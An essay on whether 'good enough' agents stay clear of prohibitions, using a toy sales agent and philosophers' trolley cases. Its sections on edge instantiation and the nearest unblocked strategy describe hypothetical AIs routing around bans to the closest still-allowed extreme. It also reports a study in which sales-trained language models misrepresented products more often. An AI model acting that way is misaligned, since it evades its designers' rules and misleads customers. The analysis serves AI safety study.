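# Does Settling for "Good Enough" Keep an Agent Away from What Is Forbidden?

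## Targets, prohibitions and the choice that satisficing leaves open

Satisficing means accepting any option whose outcome reaches a set level, instead of looking for the best option. Someone who sells a house to the first buyer offering at least $15,000 is satisficing, while someone who holds out for the highest price the house could fetch is maximizing. The idea comes from economics, and philosophers and AI researchers have since taken it up. AI researchers did so partly because they hope that an agent that stops wanting more at some point will also do fewer alarming things to get it.

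Most agents also work under prohibitions. A salesman, for example, has a quota and rules about what he may not do to meet it. The quota sets how much he must sell but leaves him to choose among many ways of selling that much, some of which may be barely within the rules. So an agent can aim for modest results and still regularly come close to a violation.

The house example comes from the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations that economic theory assumed, and he proposed a simpler scheme in which an outcome counts as 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. Psychologists call the dividing line the aspiration level; the plainer word *target* will do here. Simon anticipated the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory prices, but any sensible seller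 would prefer $25,000. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another was that if extra money matters much less past a certain point, a two-valued scale approximates what the seller cares about fairly well.

The modern definition has changed little. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) describe a search for something that meets an aspiration level. They add that people may hold separate levels for separate features (price, floor size, location) and may lower a level after repeated disappointments. But the problem arises even with a single fixed target.

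### A sales agent with two limits

In an invented example, a sales agent decides how much pressure to put on customers, *p*, and how much discount to offer them, *d*. Each can be any number from 0 up, but company rules forbid setting either above 10. Every unit of pressure or discount brings in one more sale, so total sales are *p* + *d*. The target is 12 sales.

The *permitted set* is every act that breaks no prohibition. On a graph with pressure on one axis and discount on the other, it is a square with sides of 10. The top and right-hand sides are the *prohibition boundary*, the line between permitted and forbidden acts. The other two sides, where pressure or discount is zero, aren't part of this boundary, because an agent that applies no pressure, for example, isn't close to breaking a rule about pressure.

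An act's *margin* is its distance from the nearest prohibition boundary, which here is the smaller of 10 − *p* and 10 − *d*. An act with pressure 7 and discount 4, or (7, 4), is 3 from the pressure limit and 6 from the discount limit, so its margin is 3. An act is *borderline* if its margin is below 1 and *interior* if its margin is substantial.

The act (7, 4), however, sells only 11, which is below the target. The acts that are both permitted and good enough make up the *satisfactory set*. On the graph paper, they fill the corner of the square above the line *p* + *d* = 12, a right-angled triangle with its points at (10, 2), (2, 10) and (10, 10). Its legs are 8 long, so its area is 32, about a third of the permitted area. A satisficing agent will accept any act in the triangle.

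### Why a maximizer stops at the limit

A maximizer in the same job takes (10, 10), sells 20, and has a margin of 0. If the best permitted act had pressure below 10, the agent could raise pressure slightly, stay within the rules and sell more, so that act wouldn't be the best. The same goes for discount. As long as increasing a restricted quantity still raises sales, the best permitted act takes that quantity to its limit.

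The result carries over to agents that act over long stretches of time. In safe reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible while some running cost, such as near-collisions, stays within a budget. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every policy that would be best without the budget overruns it, then every best policy within the budget spends all of it. (A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation.)

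Their proof assumes that the best policy within the budget is a cautious one that leaves some of it unspent. It then blends in a small share of one of the overspending policies, which must earn more reward. Reward and cost both rise in proportion to that share, so if the share is small enough, the total cost still fits the budget. For example, with a budget of 10, a cautious policy that costs 6 and an overspending one that costs 26, the overspending policy can make up as much as a fifth of the blend. The blend earns more than the cautious policy, which contradicts the assumption.

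Fan and colleagues regard unused budget as a missed opportunity, which may startle someone worried about prohibitions. Their training method deliberately pushes a policy out to the limit whenever it is comfortably inside. On a standard simulated navigation task, the method earned more reward than those they compared it with. This approach is reasonable because the budget is the amount of cost the designers have declared acceptable, but only if they have put the limit in the right place.

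The argument assumes that the maximizer's objective keeps rising until it reaches a limit, which isn't always true. If customers in the example took offence at pressure above 7, and each further unit lost a sale, the maximizer would stop at 7 of its own accord. Osborne's *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, a tutorial on optimization, calls a constraint *slack* when the best solution lies strictly inside it, and *binding* when the constraint holds the solution back. The pressure limit would now be slack, so the company could cut it from 10 to 9 without changing the agent's behaviour. The agent's discount would still be 10, however, because the discount limit still binds, and one binding limit is enough to bring the margin to 0. The maximizer ends up strictly inside the rules only if its objective peaks inside all of them.

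Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, call a problem *tempting* if some forbidden policy would earn more reward than the best permitted one. If a problem is not tempting, the designer could delete the prohibition and get an equally good permitted policy by maximizing reward alone.

There is some evidence about how tempting prohibited acts are for an actual sales agent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write product pitches by having simulated customers compare pairs of pitches and training the models on the winners. They then used another model to check the pitches against the product descriptions for misrepresentation. In one training arrangement, a version of Meta's Llama won about 56% of contests against the same model without this training, and the share of its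 pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, despite instructions to stay truthful.

That is roughly what we would expect from temptation, but the effect is small, and the other model's results fit this explanation poorly. In one setup, Alibaba's Qwen misrepresented products in 1.43% of pitches after training, up from 0.91%, but its win rate against its untrained self hardly changed. The experiment therefore supports the weaker claim that training for sales can make a model less likely to follow a rule of honesty. It doesn't show that dishonesty sold the products, which the simple version of the argument requires.

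### Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has described the pull towards extremes more generally. *Edge instantiation*, a LessWrong encyclopedia entry he last edited in 2016, presents the hypothesis that most goals people might try to write down for an advanced agent have their highest-scoring solution at an edge of the space of solutions, where it looks like a weird extreme to the person who set the goal. It also presents the hypothesis that simple patches won't fix this.

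Its main illustration is the sorcerer's apprentice. Somebody asks an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, wanting about four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workplace. The designer anticipates this and prohibits the agent from moving more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent then uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines, which build more machines, which flood the workplace. The agent has obeyed the prohibition, but the highest-scoring solution still available was another extreme one.

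The computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) is often quoted alongside this, but it concerns a slightly different mechanism. Russell wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The sales agent's pressure is a simpler case, because pressure contributes directly to sales. Russell's point would apply to something nobody thought to score or restrict, such as what time the agent phones people. If someone is always at home to answer at three in the morning, the agent will call then.

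Yudkowsky's companion idea, described in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the explanatory site Arbital, concerns what happens after designers restrict an agent. If they penalize its favourite plan, its next-best plan is likely to be the one that most resembles the first without triggering the penalty. In the entry's example, designers tell an AI to make people happy, and as it grows more capable it comes up with the plan of giving them heroin. When they forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they forbid every drug on the official schedule, it starts planning research into a drug that isn't on the schedule yet. Later patches stop it from administering drugs itself, so it considers paying humans to do it, and then running an advertising campaign to get people to take heroin voluntarily.

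Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem, which also show where it should not appear. The agent must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, so that blocking one route leaves its reason for taking that route intact. The setting must offer too many neighbouring plans for anyone to list. And the designers must be unable to specify fully what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because if an agent may not play in the centre square, anyone can check the other squares and confirm that none is equivalent to the centre. Tax law presumably meets all three, and the entry gives human behaviour as an example: when the law bans a profitable practice, people who expect no penalty for keeping to its letter often switch to a practice that is barely legal.

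One commenter on the entry thought the worry misplaced, because no sensible designer would build a system that maximizes an explicit quantity while excluding a list of bad solutions, a design that is hopeless for many other reasons. The reply was that advanced agents will probably maximize something over a rich space at some point, whatever their designers intended. The commenter may well be right about how people will build advanced AI. But "sell as much as you can, without doing any of the following" is an ordinary instruction to give an employee, and people already give software instructions of the same shape. An agent can end up relying on the prohibitions in such an instruction even if they are not a good theory of value.

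The sales example is a simplification compared with the heroin story, because pressure lies on a number line and the nearest unblocked act is 10. A new drug that no schedule lists can't be placed on a line like that, so its margin would be something like how much of the plan would have to change before the rule covered it. People could disagree about that in good faith.

### Barely enough and barely allowed

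If the sales agent aims for its target of 12 sales rather than as many as possible, the argument that drove the maximizer into the corner no longer applies. That argument relied on a little more pressure always being worth having, but this agent has no use for sales beyond 12. The option (6, 6) yields exactly 12 sales, which is enough.

But so will (10, 2) and (10, 10). The triangle of satisfactory acts has two kinds of edge, which are easy to confuse because people say that acts on either kind "only just" pass. Acts on the sloping side, from (10, 2) to (2, 10), are barely enough, since their sales are exactly 12. Acts on the other two sides are barely allowed, since either pressure or discount is exactly 10.

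| Act (pressure, discount) | Sales | Sales above target | Margin | If the true pressure limit is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 12 | 0 | 4 | permitted |
| (8, 8) | 16 | 4 | 2 | permitted |
| (10, 2) | 12 | 0 | 0 | violation |
| (2, 10) | 12 | 0 | 0 | permitted |
| (10, 10) | 20 | 8 | 0 | violation |

As the table shows, how close a point is to one edge is a poor guide to how close it is to the other. The point (6, 6) only just meets the target and is far from every prohibition. (10, 2) also only just meets the target, but it has no margin. (10, 10) overshoots the target by 8 and has no margin either. The familiar complaint that satisficers do the bare minimum is therefore about the sloping side, which marks the target. An agent can do the bare minimum without doing anything forbidden. This example is meant to examine the problem along the other two sides, which mark the prohibitions.

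The sloping side carries its own risk, which can feed back into the other problem. Suppose sales vary with luck, as often above *p* + *d* as below it. A plan for exactly 12 then misses the target about half the time. An agent that wants the greatest possible *chance* of reaching 12 will therefore keep raising its plan until the rules stop it at (10, 10). It has a target and only Simon's two payoff values, yet it behaves exactly like the maximizer. The cauldron example on LessWrong shows the same problem: an agent that scores 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for fewer may still build copies of itself and refill the cauldron over and over to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. To be a satisficer, an agent must accept a good enough chance of passing as well as count outcomes as pass or fail.

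### Why the distance matters

If everyone knew exactly where the limits were and every agent did what it intended, how much margin to leave would be a matter of preference, since neither (10, 2) nor (6, 6) breaks a rule.

Suppose, though, that the company has misread the law and the true limit on pressure is 9. Then (10, 2) is a violation. The agent that chose (6, 6) is still within the law, even though it didn't know about the mistake, because it had 4 to spare and the limit was off by only 1. The agent at (2, 10) is also within the law, but only because the error was in the limit on pressure. If the error had been in the limit on discounts, that agent would have broken the law instead. Margin therefore measures the distance to the *nearest* boundary, because nobody can say beforehand which limit will turn out to be wrong.

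An imprecise agent runs into the same difficulty even when the limits are exactly right. If it aims at a pressure of 10 and is equally likely to apply slightly more or slightly less, it will break the rule about half the time. If its discounts also vary in the same way, independently of the pressure, an agent aiming at (10, 10) will break at least one rule three times in four.

Liu and colleagues study this weakness in learning agents. They show that in a tempting problem, the best permitted policy has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. They conclude that this policy will be vulnerable, because small errors in what the agent observes can push its cost over the limit. The equality also holds only on average, so unless the cost never varies, some individual runs exceed the limit even when the agent's observations are accurate.

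Chemical engineers have long dealt with this problem. Soliman, Swartz and Baker (2008) explain in *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* that the most profitable steady state of a chemical plant generally lies where several constraints meet, as at (10, 10). Plants can't stay within their limits there because conditions fluctuate, so engineers deliberately give up some profit by moving the operating point back into the permitted region. They call the distance *back-off*. The best distance depends on how the plant responds, the kind and size of disturbance they expect, and the control system.

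A satisficer seems able to get the same margin without giving up anything it cares about. Moving from (10, 10) to (6, 6) loses 8 sales, which matters to a maximizer but not to an agent with a target of 12. But that agent may still not move, since the definition of satisficing doesn't require it to.

### The choice that remains

Simon noted in passing that his procedure guarantees neither that a satisfactory option exists nor that there is only one. In the sales example, the satisfactory options fill a triangle, but the agent can perform only one act. Whatever determines which act it performs is the agent's *selection rule*.

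The word "rule" may suggest more deliberation than there is. *Picking vs. Choosing*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, recounts a distinction drawn by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser: people *choose* when their preferences settle which option they take, and *pick* when they are indifferent and just take one. A satisficer that sees nothing to distinguish one satisfactory act from another is picking. Something still causes it to take one act over another, even though it has no reason to prefer that act. A shopper with no preference among identical tins of soup takes one from the front of the shelf, so the tin they get depends on who stacked the shelf. For an artificial agent, the cause might be the order in which it considers plans, or a random draw.

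The rule that selects among acceptable plans can also be a maximizer. LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, an entry on agents that don't try too hard, describes an AI whose task is to paint one car pink and which may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. An ordinary trip to the paint shop qualifies, but so does a colossal project that raises the chance to 99.999999%. If even one step inside the agent ranks plans by some measure, such as speed or how little disk space they use, an extreme plan can come out ahead, and the satisficing step will accept it.

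The sales agent could go wrong in the same unremarkable way. If pressure is free and discounts cost the company money, an agent that takes the cheapest satisfactory act will use all the pressure it is allowed and make up the remainder with discounts, which puts it at (10, 2). It meets its target exactly and does not seek a thirteenth sale, but its margin is 0. With a different rule for choosing among satisfactory acts, it might have landed on (6, 6). For any agent that settles for good enough, we therefore need to ask which rule picks the act and what margin results.

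## Mary's Choice: a killing that is good enough

Philosophers have applied satisficing to morality, where the outcome for everybody has to be good enough. They wanted to soften consequentialist theories, which judge an act by its consequences and usually require the act with the best consequences. As Joe Slater notes in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), this requirement makes going to the cinema or buying a spare pair of shoes wrong, because the time or money could do more good elsewhere. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed *satisficing consequentialism*, on which an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even if they are not the best.

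In the lecture *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, Slote defended the claim that people may rationally turn down what is better for themselves because something else is good enough, though he granted that such views "at first seem bizarre and implausible". His claim goes further than Simon's because it covers someone who knows that more is available and declines it. Simon's house seller accepts $15,000 partly because he can't know what the next offer will be.

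Tim Mulgan's *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* (2001) raises the best-known moral objection to the proposal by describing a case where killing an innocent man counts as good enough.

### Four ways to stop a trolley

John Turri sets out the case, which Mulgan calls Mary's Choice, in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* (2005). A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the line with a heavy sandbag, a lighter sandbag and an innocent bystander named Bob. If she does nothing, all ten passengers will die. She knows exactly what each option would lead to, and none would require her to sacrifice anything.

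| Mary's act | What happens | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | The trolley stops | 0 |
| Throw the lighter sandbag | The trolley teeters on the edge and two passengers fall out | 2 |
| Throw Bob | The trolley kills Bob, then teeters slightly, and one passenger falls out | 2 |
| Shoot Bob | Bob's body covers the track and stops the trolley | 1 |

Mulgan and Turri agree that Mary must throw the heavy sandbag, and that any theory that says otherwise is false.

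The argument against satisficing starts with throwing the lighter sandbag, which saves eight people out of ten. A theory that lets people do less than the best should presumably count that result as good enough. Any result at least as good must then be good enough too. Shooting Bob has a better result, because it leaves one person dead instead of two. Satisficing consequentialism permits any act with a good enough result, so it permits Mary to shoot Bob. That is absurd, so the theory is false. If only deaths count, the same reasoning also lets her throw Bob, since that leaves two people dead, as throwing the lighter sandbag does.

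Setting a higher target doesn't help. Slote suggested that an act might be good enough if its result reaches some percentage of the best possible. If we score each act by the number of passengers saved, minus one if Mary kills Bob, the heavy sandbag scores 10, shooting Bob scores 9, and the other two acts score 8. All four acts meet a target of 80%. A target of 90% excludes the lighter sandbag but still permits shooting Bob. Any higher target excludes the shooting but leaves only the heavy sandbag, so the theory then requires the best result. No target can permit the lighter sandbag and forbid the shooting, because a target judges acts by their results, and the shooting has the better result.

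Slater presents this as a general dilemma for Slote's approach. If the threshold is strict, the theory is about as demanding as the one it was supposed to soften. If the threshold is loose enough to help in everyday life, the theory will permit some abhorrent acts.

This argument concerns what the theory permits, and we can infer very little from it about what Mary will do. She could accept satisficing consequentialism and still throw the heavy sandbag. If she picked one of the four acts at random, she would kill Bob half the time, and if she couldn't stand violence, she would never kill him. Mulgan's case establishes that the theory has no selection rule that would keep her from killing Bob, but it provides no evidence of how often a real satisficer would do something like this.

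### Making things worse for no reason

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Ben Bradley (2006) raises an objection that applies beyond murder cases like Mary's Choice. Bradley formulates several versions of the theory and argues that all of them permit "the gratuitous prevention of goodness", which means bringing about a worse outcome to stop a better one.

Suppose we change the trolley case so that the brakes work and the trolley is about to stop safely by itself. If eight survivors out of ten is good enough, Mary may jam the brakes so that two people fall out and die, even though all ten would have survived if she had done nothing.

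According to Slater, one version Bradley considered does avoid the charge. It takes the agent's own sacrifice into account, but Bradley rejected it because it permits selfish acts that seem obviously wrong.

Ordinary consequentialists have long faced objections about murder too, such as the case of a surgeon who secretly kills one person and uses the organs to save five. They can reply that this murder has the best consequences, and that our intuitions mislead us because murders usually have terrible ones. Slater points out that a satisficer can't say this about shooting Bob, because it is worse than throwing the heavy sandbag by the satisficer's own standard.

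### Asking for the best when it costs little

Turri replies that the lighter sandbag was never good enough. He proposes that no outcome is good enough if the agent could have brought about a better one without giving up anything that matters much to her. Mary gives up nothing by using the heavy sandbag, so no outcome worse than the one it produces is good enough. Turri thinks this keeps what was attractive about satisficing, since nobody can complain that morality is too demanding when it requires a better result that involves no sacrifice.

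The reply deals with the original case by making Mary a maximizer whenever nothing important to her is at stake. Turri therefore considers a variant in which Mary has an old spinal injury and throwing the heavy sandbag will paralyse her. He answers that his condition is only a necessary one, so it doesn't imply that she may throw the lighter sandbag instead. He also says it isn't clear to him that she must accept paralysis, and that intuitions get fuzzier when large personal sacrifices are involved.

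Both points are fair, but Turri's condition has a worse consequence in this variant. Now that using the heavy sandbag would leave Mary paralyzed, the best outcome she can reach without sacrificing anything important is the one where she shoots Bob and one person dies. The lighter sandbag isn't good enough, because it leaves two people dead. Mary is left with paralysis or murder, and if some further condition rules out murder, she has to accept paralysis. A defender of Turri could say that Mary would also sacrifice something important by killing a man, as most people would, but then Bob's safety depends on how Mary happens to feel about killing.

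Richard Yetter Chappell proposes a more elaborate repair in *Willpower Satisficing* (2019). In this view, morality may not demand too much willpower. Regular exercise may be good for a lazy person on the whole, and even feel good at the time, but it is still hard, and Chappell thinks we mean that kind of difficulty when we call a demand burdensome. Let *X* be the most willpower that morality can require of someone in a situation. An act is permissible if the agent could not have done more good with *X* willpower or with the amount the act itself takes, whichever is greater.

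The second part of that rule matters in a case by the philosopher Joe Horton, which Slater retells. A collapsing building is about to crush two children. You can do nothing, save one child, or save both, but your arms will be crushed if you save either one or both. The sacrifice is so great that you are allowed to do nothing. But if you do make it, saving only one child seems wrong. It is also wrong under Chappell's rule, because saving both would take no more willpower.

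Chappell sets *X* by asking when we would blame someone. *X* is the effort a particular person must make to show adequate concern for others, so it is higher for a selfish person than for a kind one. For someone who *wants* to do harm, *X* is high enough to cover the effort of holding back. In Mary's Choice, we would certainly blame a person who couldn't be bothered to throw a heavy sandbag, so Mary must throw it.

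Slater accepts that this is probably the right result for Mulgan's case. He answers Chappell by making the killing slightly easier than pushing the sandbag in a situation where the agent needn't do anything at all. In his recipe for such cases, doing nothing takes no effort, a second act takes 5 units of effort and produces 10 units of good, and a third takes slightly more effort and produces 10,000. If *X* is zero, Chappell's rule permits all three, because each does as much good as possible for the effort it takes. We can then let the second act be shooting Bob and the third be pushing the heavy sandbag. Slater observes that Chappell himself says doing a little good is never permissible when slightly more effort would do a huge amount.

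One amendment to the rule would forbid an act whenever another would do much more good for each extra unit of effort. Slater calls this promising but also gives a counterexample. An agent can reach either the sandbag or the gun, but she would lose her legs on the way to either, so she may permissibly stay where she is. She also hates Bob and has always wanted to shoot someone, so heading for the sandbag would take vastly more willpower than heading for the gun. The extra good then no longer justifies the extra effort, and the amended rule permits the murder *because* she hates him.

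Chappell's provision for malicious people may not help here. It relies on the assumption that they would do better to hold back, but in Slater's case holding back means ten people die. The case is outlandish, and Slater acknowledges that a consequentialist might distrust our intuitions about it. But Mulgan's case was outlandish too, and philosophers took it seriously enough to abandon the simpler theory.

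Konstantin Weber (2025) has since proposed in *When Enough Is Not Enough* that the ratio of an act's utility to its burden must be high enough. This threshold would replace both Slote's threshold for outcomes and Chappell's for effort, but if several acts meet it, the agent still needs another basis for choosing among them.

Turri and Chappell do decide among the acts, by telling Mary to get the best result she can within some limit on the burden to her. In Mulgan's version this protects Bob, but only because the best act happens to be harmless. Without the heavy sandbag on the bridge, the best remaining result is that Mary shoots Bob and one person dies instead of two. This would probably not trouble Chappell, since he describes moral concern as concern for welfare, with no separate weight for rules against killing. Anyone who wanted to forbid killing Bob would need to add a separate rule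 against it.

### Choosing less for the sake of something else

Chris Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, argues that both sides have been mixing up two ways of choosing less than the best. In what he calls *motivated submaximization*, an agent wants as much good as possible but settles for less because something else matters too. For example, the best option might violate somebody's rights. A satisficer, in Tucker's sense, wants only a certain amount of good and takes an option because it provides that much. He argues that most supposed defences of satisficing actually defend motivated submaximization.

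An objection to the satisficer has two steps. First, if one option is better than another, that is always some reason to choose it, even when the other is good enough. The philosophers Tucker cites for this step include Philip Pettit, who responded to Slote in the same 1984 volume. Second, anyone with such a reason needs an opposing consideration before they may choose the worse option. A satisficer has none, so the satisficer's choice is wrong.

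Tucker accepts the first step and rejects the second. He suggests that some reasons *justify* a choice without *requiring* it. On the view he sketches, well-being requires us to take improvements until we are doing well, and after that it only justifies taking more. Suppose somebody can have either 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one. The 9 million units are an excellent reason to take the first option and an equally good reason to take the second, which also contains them. Bradley objects that a satisficer has no reason to pass up the best option, and Tucker replies that there is a reason, though it supports more than one option.

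This may rescue the satisficer from the charge of irrationality, but it gives Mary no reason to choose one option over another. If saving eight passengers is enough, she has the same reason to throw the lighter sandbag, to throw the heavy one and to shoot Bob, namely that the act saves enough passengers.

An agent who settles for less because of people's rights is in a different position. Tucker's example is someone who aims at the greatest good and takes the best option that violates nobody's rights. That is a selection rule, and it tells Mary to throw the heavy sandbag. (Opposing considerations don't always provide one. Tucker also discusses a genie who offers any level of well-being you care to name. There is no highest level, so you have to stop somewhere, but that is no reason to stop at one number instead of another.)

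This selection rule has a drawback for someone worried about prohibitions, though. "Do as much good as you can without violating anyone's rights" has the same form as "sell as much as you can within the rules", and the sales agent who followed the second instruction went to (10, 10), with a margin of zero. The agent whose choices philosophers find easiest to justify may therefore end up right at the limit. Tucker's satisficer could also end up there, or at (6, 6), because an act only has to reach the target.

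### Forbidding Mary to kill

The obvious remedy is to prohibit killing. Philosophers call such a rule a *side constraint* because it restricts how an agent may pursue outcomes, however good they are. In *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006), Peter Vallentyne argues that morality contains such constraints and that ends don't always justify the means. The following extension of Mary's Choice is invented and isn't part of Mulgan's argument.

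Suppose Mary is still a satisficer, but she must not kill anyone. She can no longer throw Bob or shoot him dead, which leaves the two sandbags. (If she throws the lighter one, two passengers die, but most people would say that she failed to save them, not that she killed them.) So far the constraint works as intended, because neither sandbag brings her close to killing Bob.

Mulgan needed only four options, but Mary would have more on a real bridge. Suppose she could also shoot Bob in the thigh, so that he falls with his legs across the track and stops the trolley. All ten passengers live. Bob loses his legs but survives, so Mary hasn't killed anyone. On almost any ranking of outcomes, one maimed man is better than two dead passengers. If the lighter sandbag is good enough, maiming Bob is too, by the same reasoning that earlier made killing him good enough. The constraint has removed the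 killing from the satisfactory set, but Mulgan's argument still applies to the acts that remain.

Maiming Bob is also borderline. If the bullet hits an artery or the ambulance is slow, he dies, and Mary has done what she was forbidden to do. A bad throw of the heavy sandbag might kill some passengers, but it is unlikely to kill Bob. Both acts comfortably exceed the target, so the target gives Mary no basis for choosing between them.

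We could extend the prohibition to cover serious injury. Mary might then threaten Bob at gunpoint until he climbs down and wedges something under the wheels himself, at some risk to his life. This resembles the AI that switched to cocaine when its designers banned heroin, but that AI was after the highest score it could still get. Mary isn't, so nothing pushes her towards hurting or threatening Bob. She might throw a sandbag every time, but her theory gives her no reason to prefer it.

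If the heavy sandbag is missing, an agent who wants the best result that doesn't involve killing has a strong reason to maim Bob, since then nobody dies instead of two people. A satisficer can still throw the lighter sandbag and stay well away from the prohibition, but then the two passengers die, and it is far from obvious that Mary should let that happen. In the sales example, an agent with a target of 12 could move from (10, 10) to (6, 6) without losing anything it wanted. Whether Mary loses anything she wants depends on whether she still cares about the two passengers once the outcome is good enough.

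Sometimes a broader rule would solve the problem. If Mary may not do anything to Bob, she has to use the sandbags, and it is hard to think of a worrying act that the rule only barely allows. The rule would also stop her from pulling Bob out of danger, but that may not matter on this bridge. A sales agent couldn't work under a similar rule, because the job involves putting some pressure on customers.

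## Taking the first or the easiest act that is good enough

Mary could see all four of her options at once, but Herbert Simon designed satisficing for people who have to search for theirs, as most people do. He worked out the procedure in two papers, from 1955 and 1956, and summarized it in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The searcher takes the first option that reaches the target, so the procedure does include a selection rule.

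In the 1955 paper, Simon pointed out that we can predict the result only if we know the order of the search. A house seller's offers arrive in a definite order, which determines the first acceptable one. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another. If several moves would force mate, Simon thought it very hard to predict which one the player would choose, because nobody had a theory of the order in which players examine moves.

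Stopping early saves a lot of work. Simon tried the approach on two positions from the middle of a chess game, looking eight moves ahead for each side. The rules allow about 10²⁴ sequences of that length, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 in each position. However, a player who stops early learns nothing about the remaining sequences, some of which may be just as good and less risky.

### The order of the search

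In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) describes satisficing as a *stopping rule*. Suppose you walk down a cafeteria line looking for a balanced and reasonably tasty meal. If you are satisficing, you take the first such meal you see, whereas if you are optimizing, you keep going until the line ends or you run out of time, and then take the best meal you have seen.

A more sophisticated optimizer may also stop early, because the chance of finding something better no longer justifies the search. Schmidtz denies that satisficers are unknowingly doing this calculation. They stop because the meal is good enough, and they don't need to know how likely a better one is. Schmidtz's acquaintance Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house he looked at had 85%, so he bought it, and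 he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote. If he had visited the houses in a different order, he might well have bought a different one.

The order of the options matters more when something is forbidden. Suppose the cafeteria customer must not eat nuts. A curry near the start of the line may contain traces of them, and a soup near the end comes from a nut-free kitchen. If both are good enough and the customer doesn't count a trace warning as breaking the rule, they will take the curry because they reach it first. The layout of the counter therefore affects their risk of eating nuts.

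The sales agent has to reach 12 sales with pressure and discount each capped at 10. Here are five ways it could search, all with the same target and rules.

| How the agent searches | Where it stops | Sales | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises pressure and discount together from 0 | (6, 6) | 12 | 4 |
| Raises pressure three times as fast as discount | (9, 3) | 12 | 1 |
| Raises pressure to its limit, then adds discount | (10, 2) | 12 | 0 |
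| Raises discount to its limit, then adds pressure | (2, 10) | 12 | 0 |
| Tries the acts with the most sales first | (10, 10) | 20 | 0 |

The agent in the last row is a satisficer by definition, since it takes the first act that reaches the target, but the first act it considers is the one a maximizer would have chosen.

The second row shows where a search from zero becomes worrying. If the agent raises pressure more than three times as fast as discount, pressure will be above 9 when it reaches 12 sales, which makes the act borderline. If it raises pressure five times as fast, it reaches the limit and the target at the same time. An agent can therefore raise pressure much faster than discount and still stop with some margin, if it takes small steps. If it raises both by 4 at a time, it goes from (4, 4), which isn't enough, to (8, 8), which overshoots the target and leaves a margin of only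 2.

Simon compared satisficing to a *feasibility test* in linear programming, a mathematical method for planning with limited resources. A planner normally checks whether a plan stays within every limit, such as the size of the workforce, and then looks for the best plan that does. A satisficer can add its target to the list of limits and skip the search for the best plan. The sales agent's list would be *p* ≤ 10, *d* ≤ 10 and *p* + *d* ≥ 12. The test gives only a pass or a fail, and (10, 2) and (6, 6) both pass. A coding agent does much the same thing when it tries one fix after another until its tests pass.

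### When the target moves

So far the target has stayed at 12, but Simon's targets change with experience. He suggested that people raise their aspirations when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when such options are hard to find, though he called this a vague principle. He meant it to fill two gaps in his procedure. When no option is satisfactory, the target falls until one is, and when too many are, it rises until only a few remain, a result he called "near-uniqueness".

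Near-uniqueness of the satisfactory acts would settle which one the agent takes, but in the sales example the acts left are all borderline. Suppose the agent raises pressure and discount together and aims higher after every easy success. With a target of *T* sales, it stops at (*T*/2, *T*/2), so its margin is 10 − *T*/2. The margin is 4 at a target of 12, 2 at 16, and 1 at 18. Above 18, every satisfactory act is borderline whatever the order of search, because an agent that keeps both quantities at 9 or less can't sell more than 18. At 20, the only satisfactory act is (10, 10).

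In his lecture, Simon said that choice with moving aspirations might, in the long run, be equivalent to optimal choice once the effort of searching is counted. The sales agent's target could stop short of 20 if looking for better acts becomes more trouble than the extra sales are worth. The agent would then keep some margin, but only because searching takes effort.

Agents may also respond to experience by changing how widely they search. Simon thought that an agent that finds satisfactory options easily might consider fewer of them, and that a persistent agent that finds none might search more widely before lowering its target. A wider search could turn up a safe option it had missed or a borderline one it had never considered. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant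 to stick to the options allowed, and tried to invent others that depended less on luck. This evidence is casual, and financial ruin isn't the same as breaking a rule, but it suggests that some people steer their search away from danger. Nothing in the stopping rule would make an artificial agent do the same.

### The cheapest act that will do

An act can be easy to find or easy to carry out. To take the satisfactory act that is easiest to carry out, an agent has to compare the effort each one requires.

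When pressure was free, the sales agent's cheapest satisfactory act was (10, 2), and it remains the cheapest as long as pressure costs less than discount. Suppose each unit of pressure costs the agent 1 and each unit of discount costs it 2. Sales beyond 12 only add to the cost, so the agent will choose an act on the sloping side of the triangle, where discount is 12 − *p* and the total cost is *p* + 2(12 − *p*), or 24 − *p*. Each unit of discount that the agent replaces with pressure saves it 1, so it keeps replacing discount until it reaches the pressure limit at (10, 2). That act costs 14, while (6, 6) costs 18 and (2, 10) costs 22.

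This is the argument that took the maximizer to (10, 10), with savings in place of sales. The agent is a satisficer about sales, but it still optimizes by minimizing cost, and here only the prohibition stops it from using more pressure. The same will happen whenever the restricted resource is the cheap one and the agent can't reach its target with the permitted amount of that resource alone. If the target were 8, the cheapest act would be (8, 0), which has a margin of 2 because the agent would have no use for more pressure.

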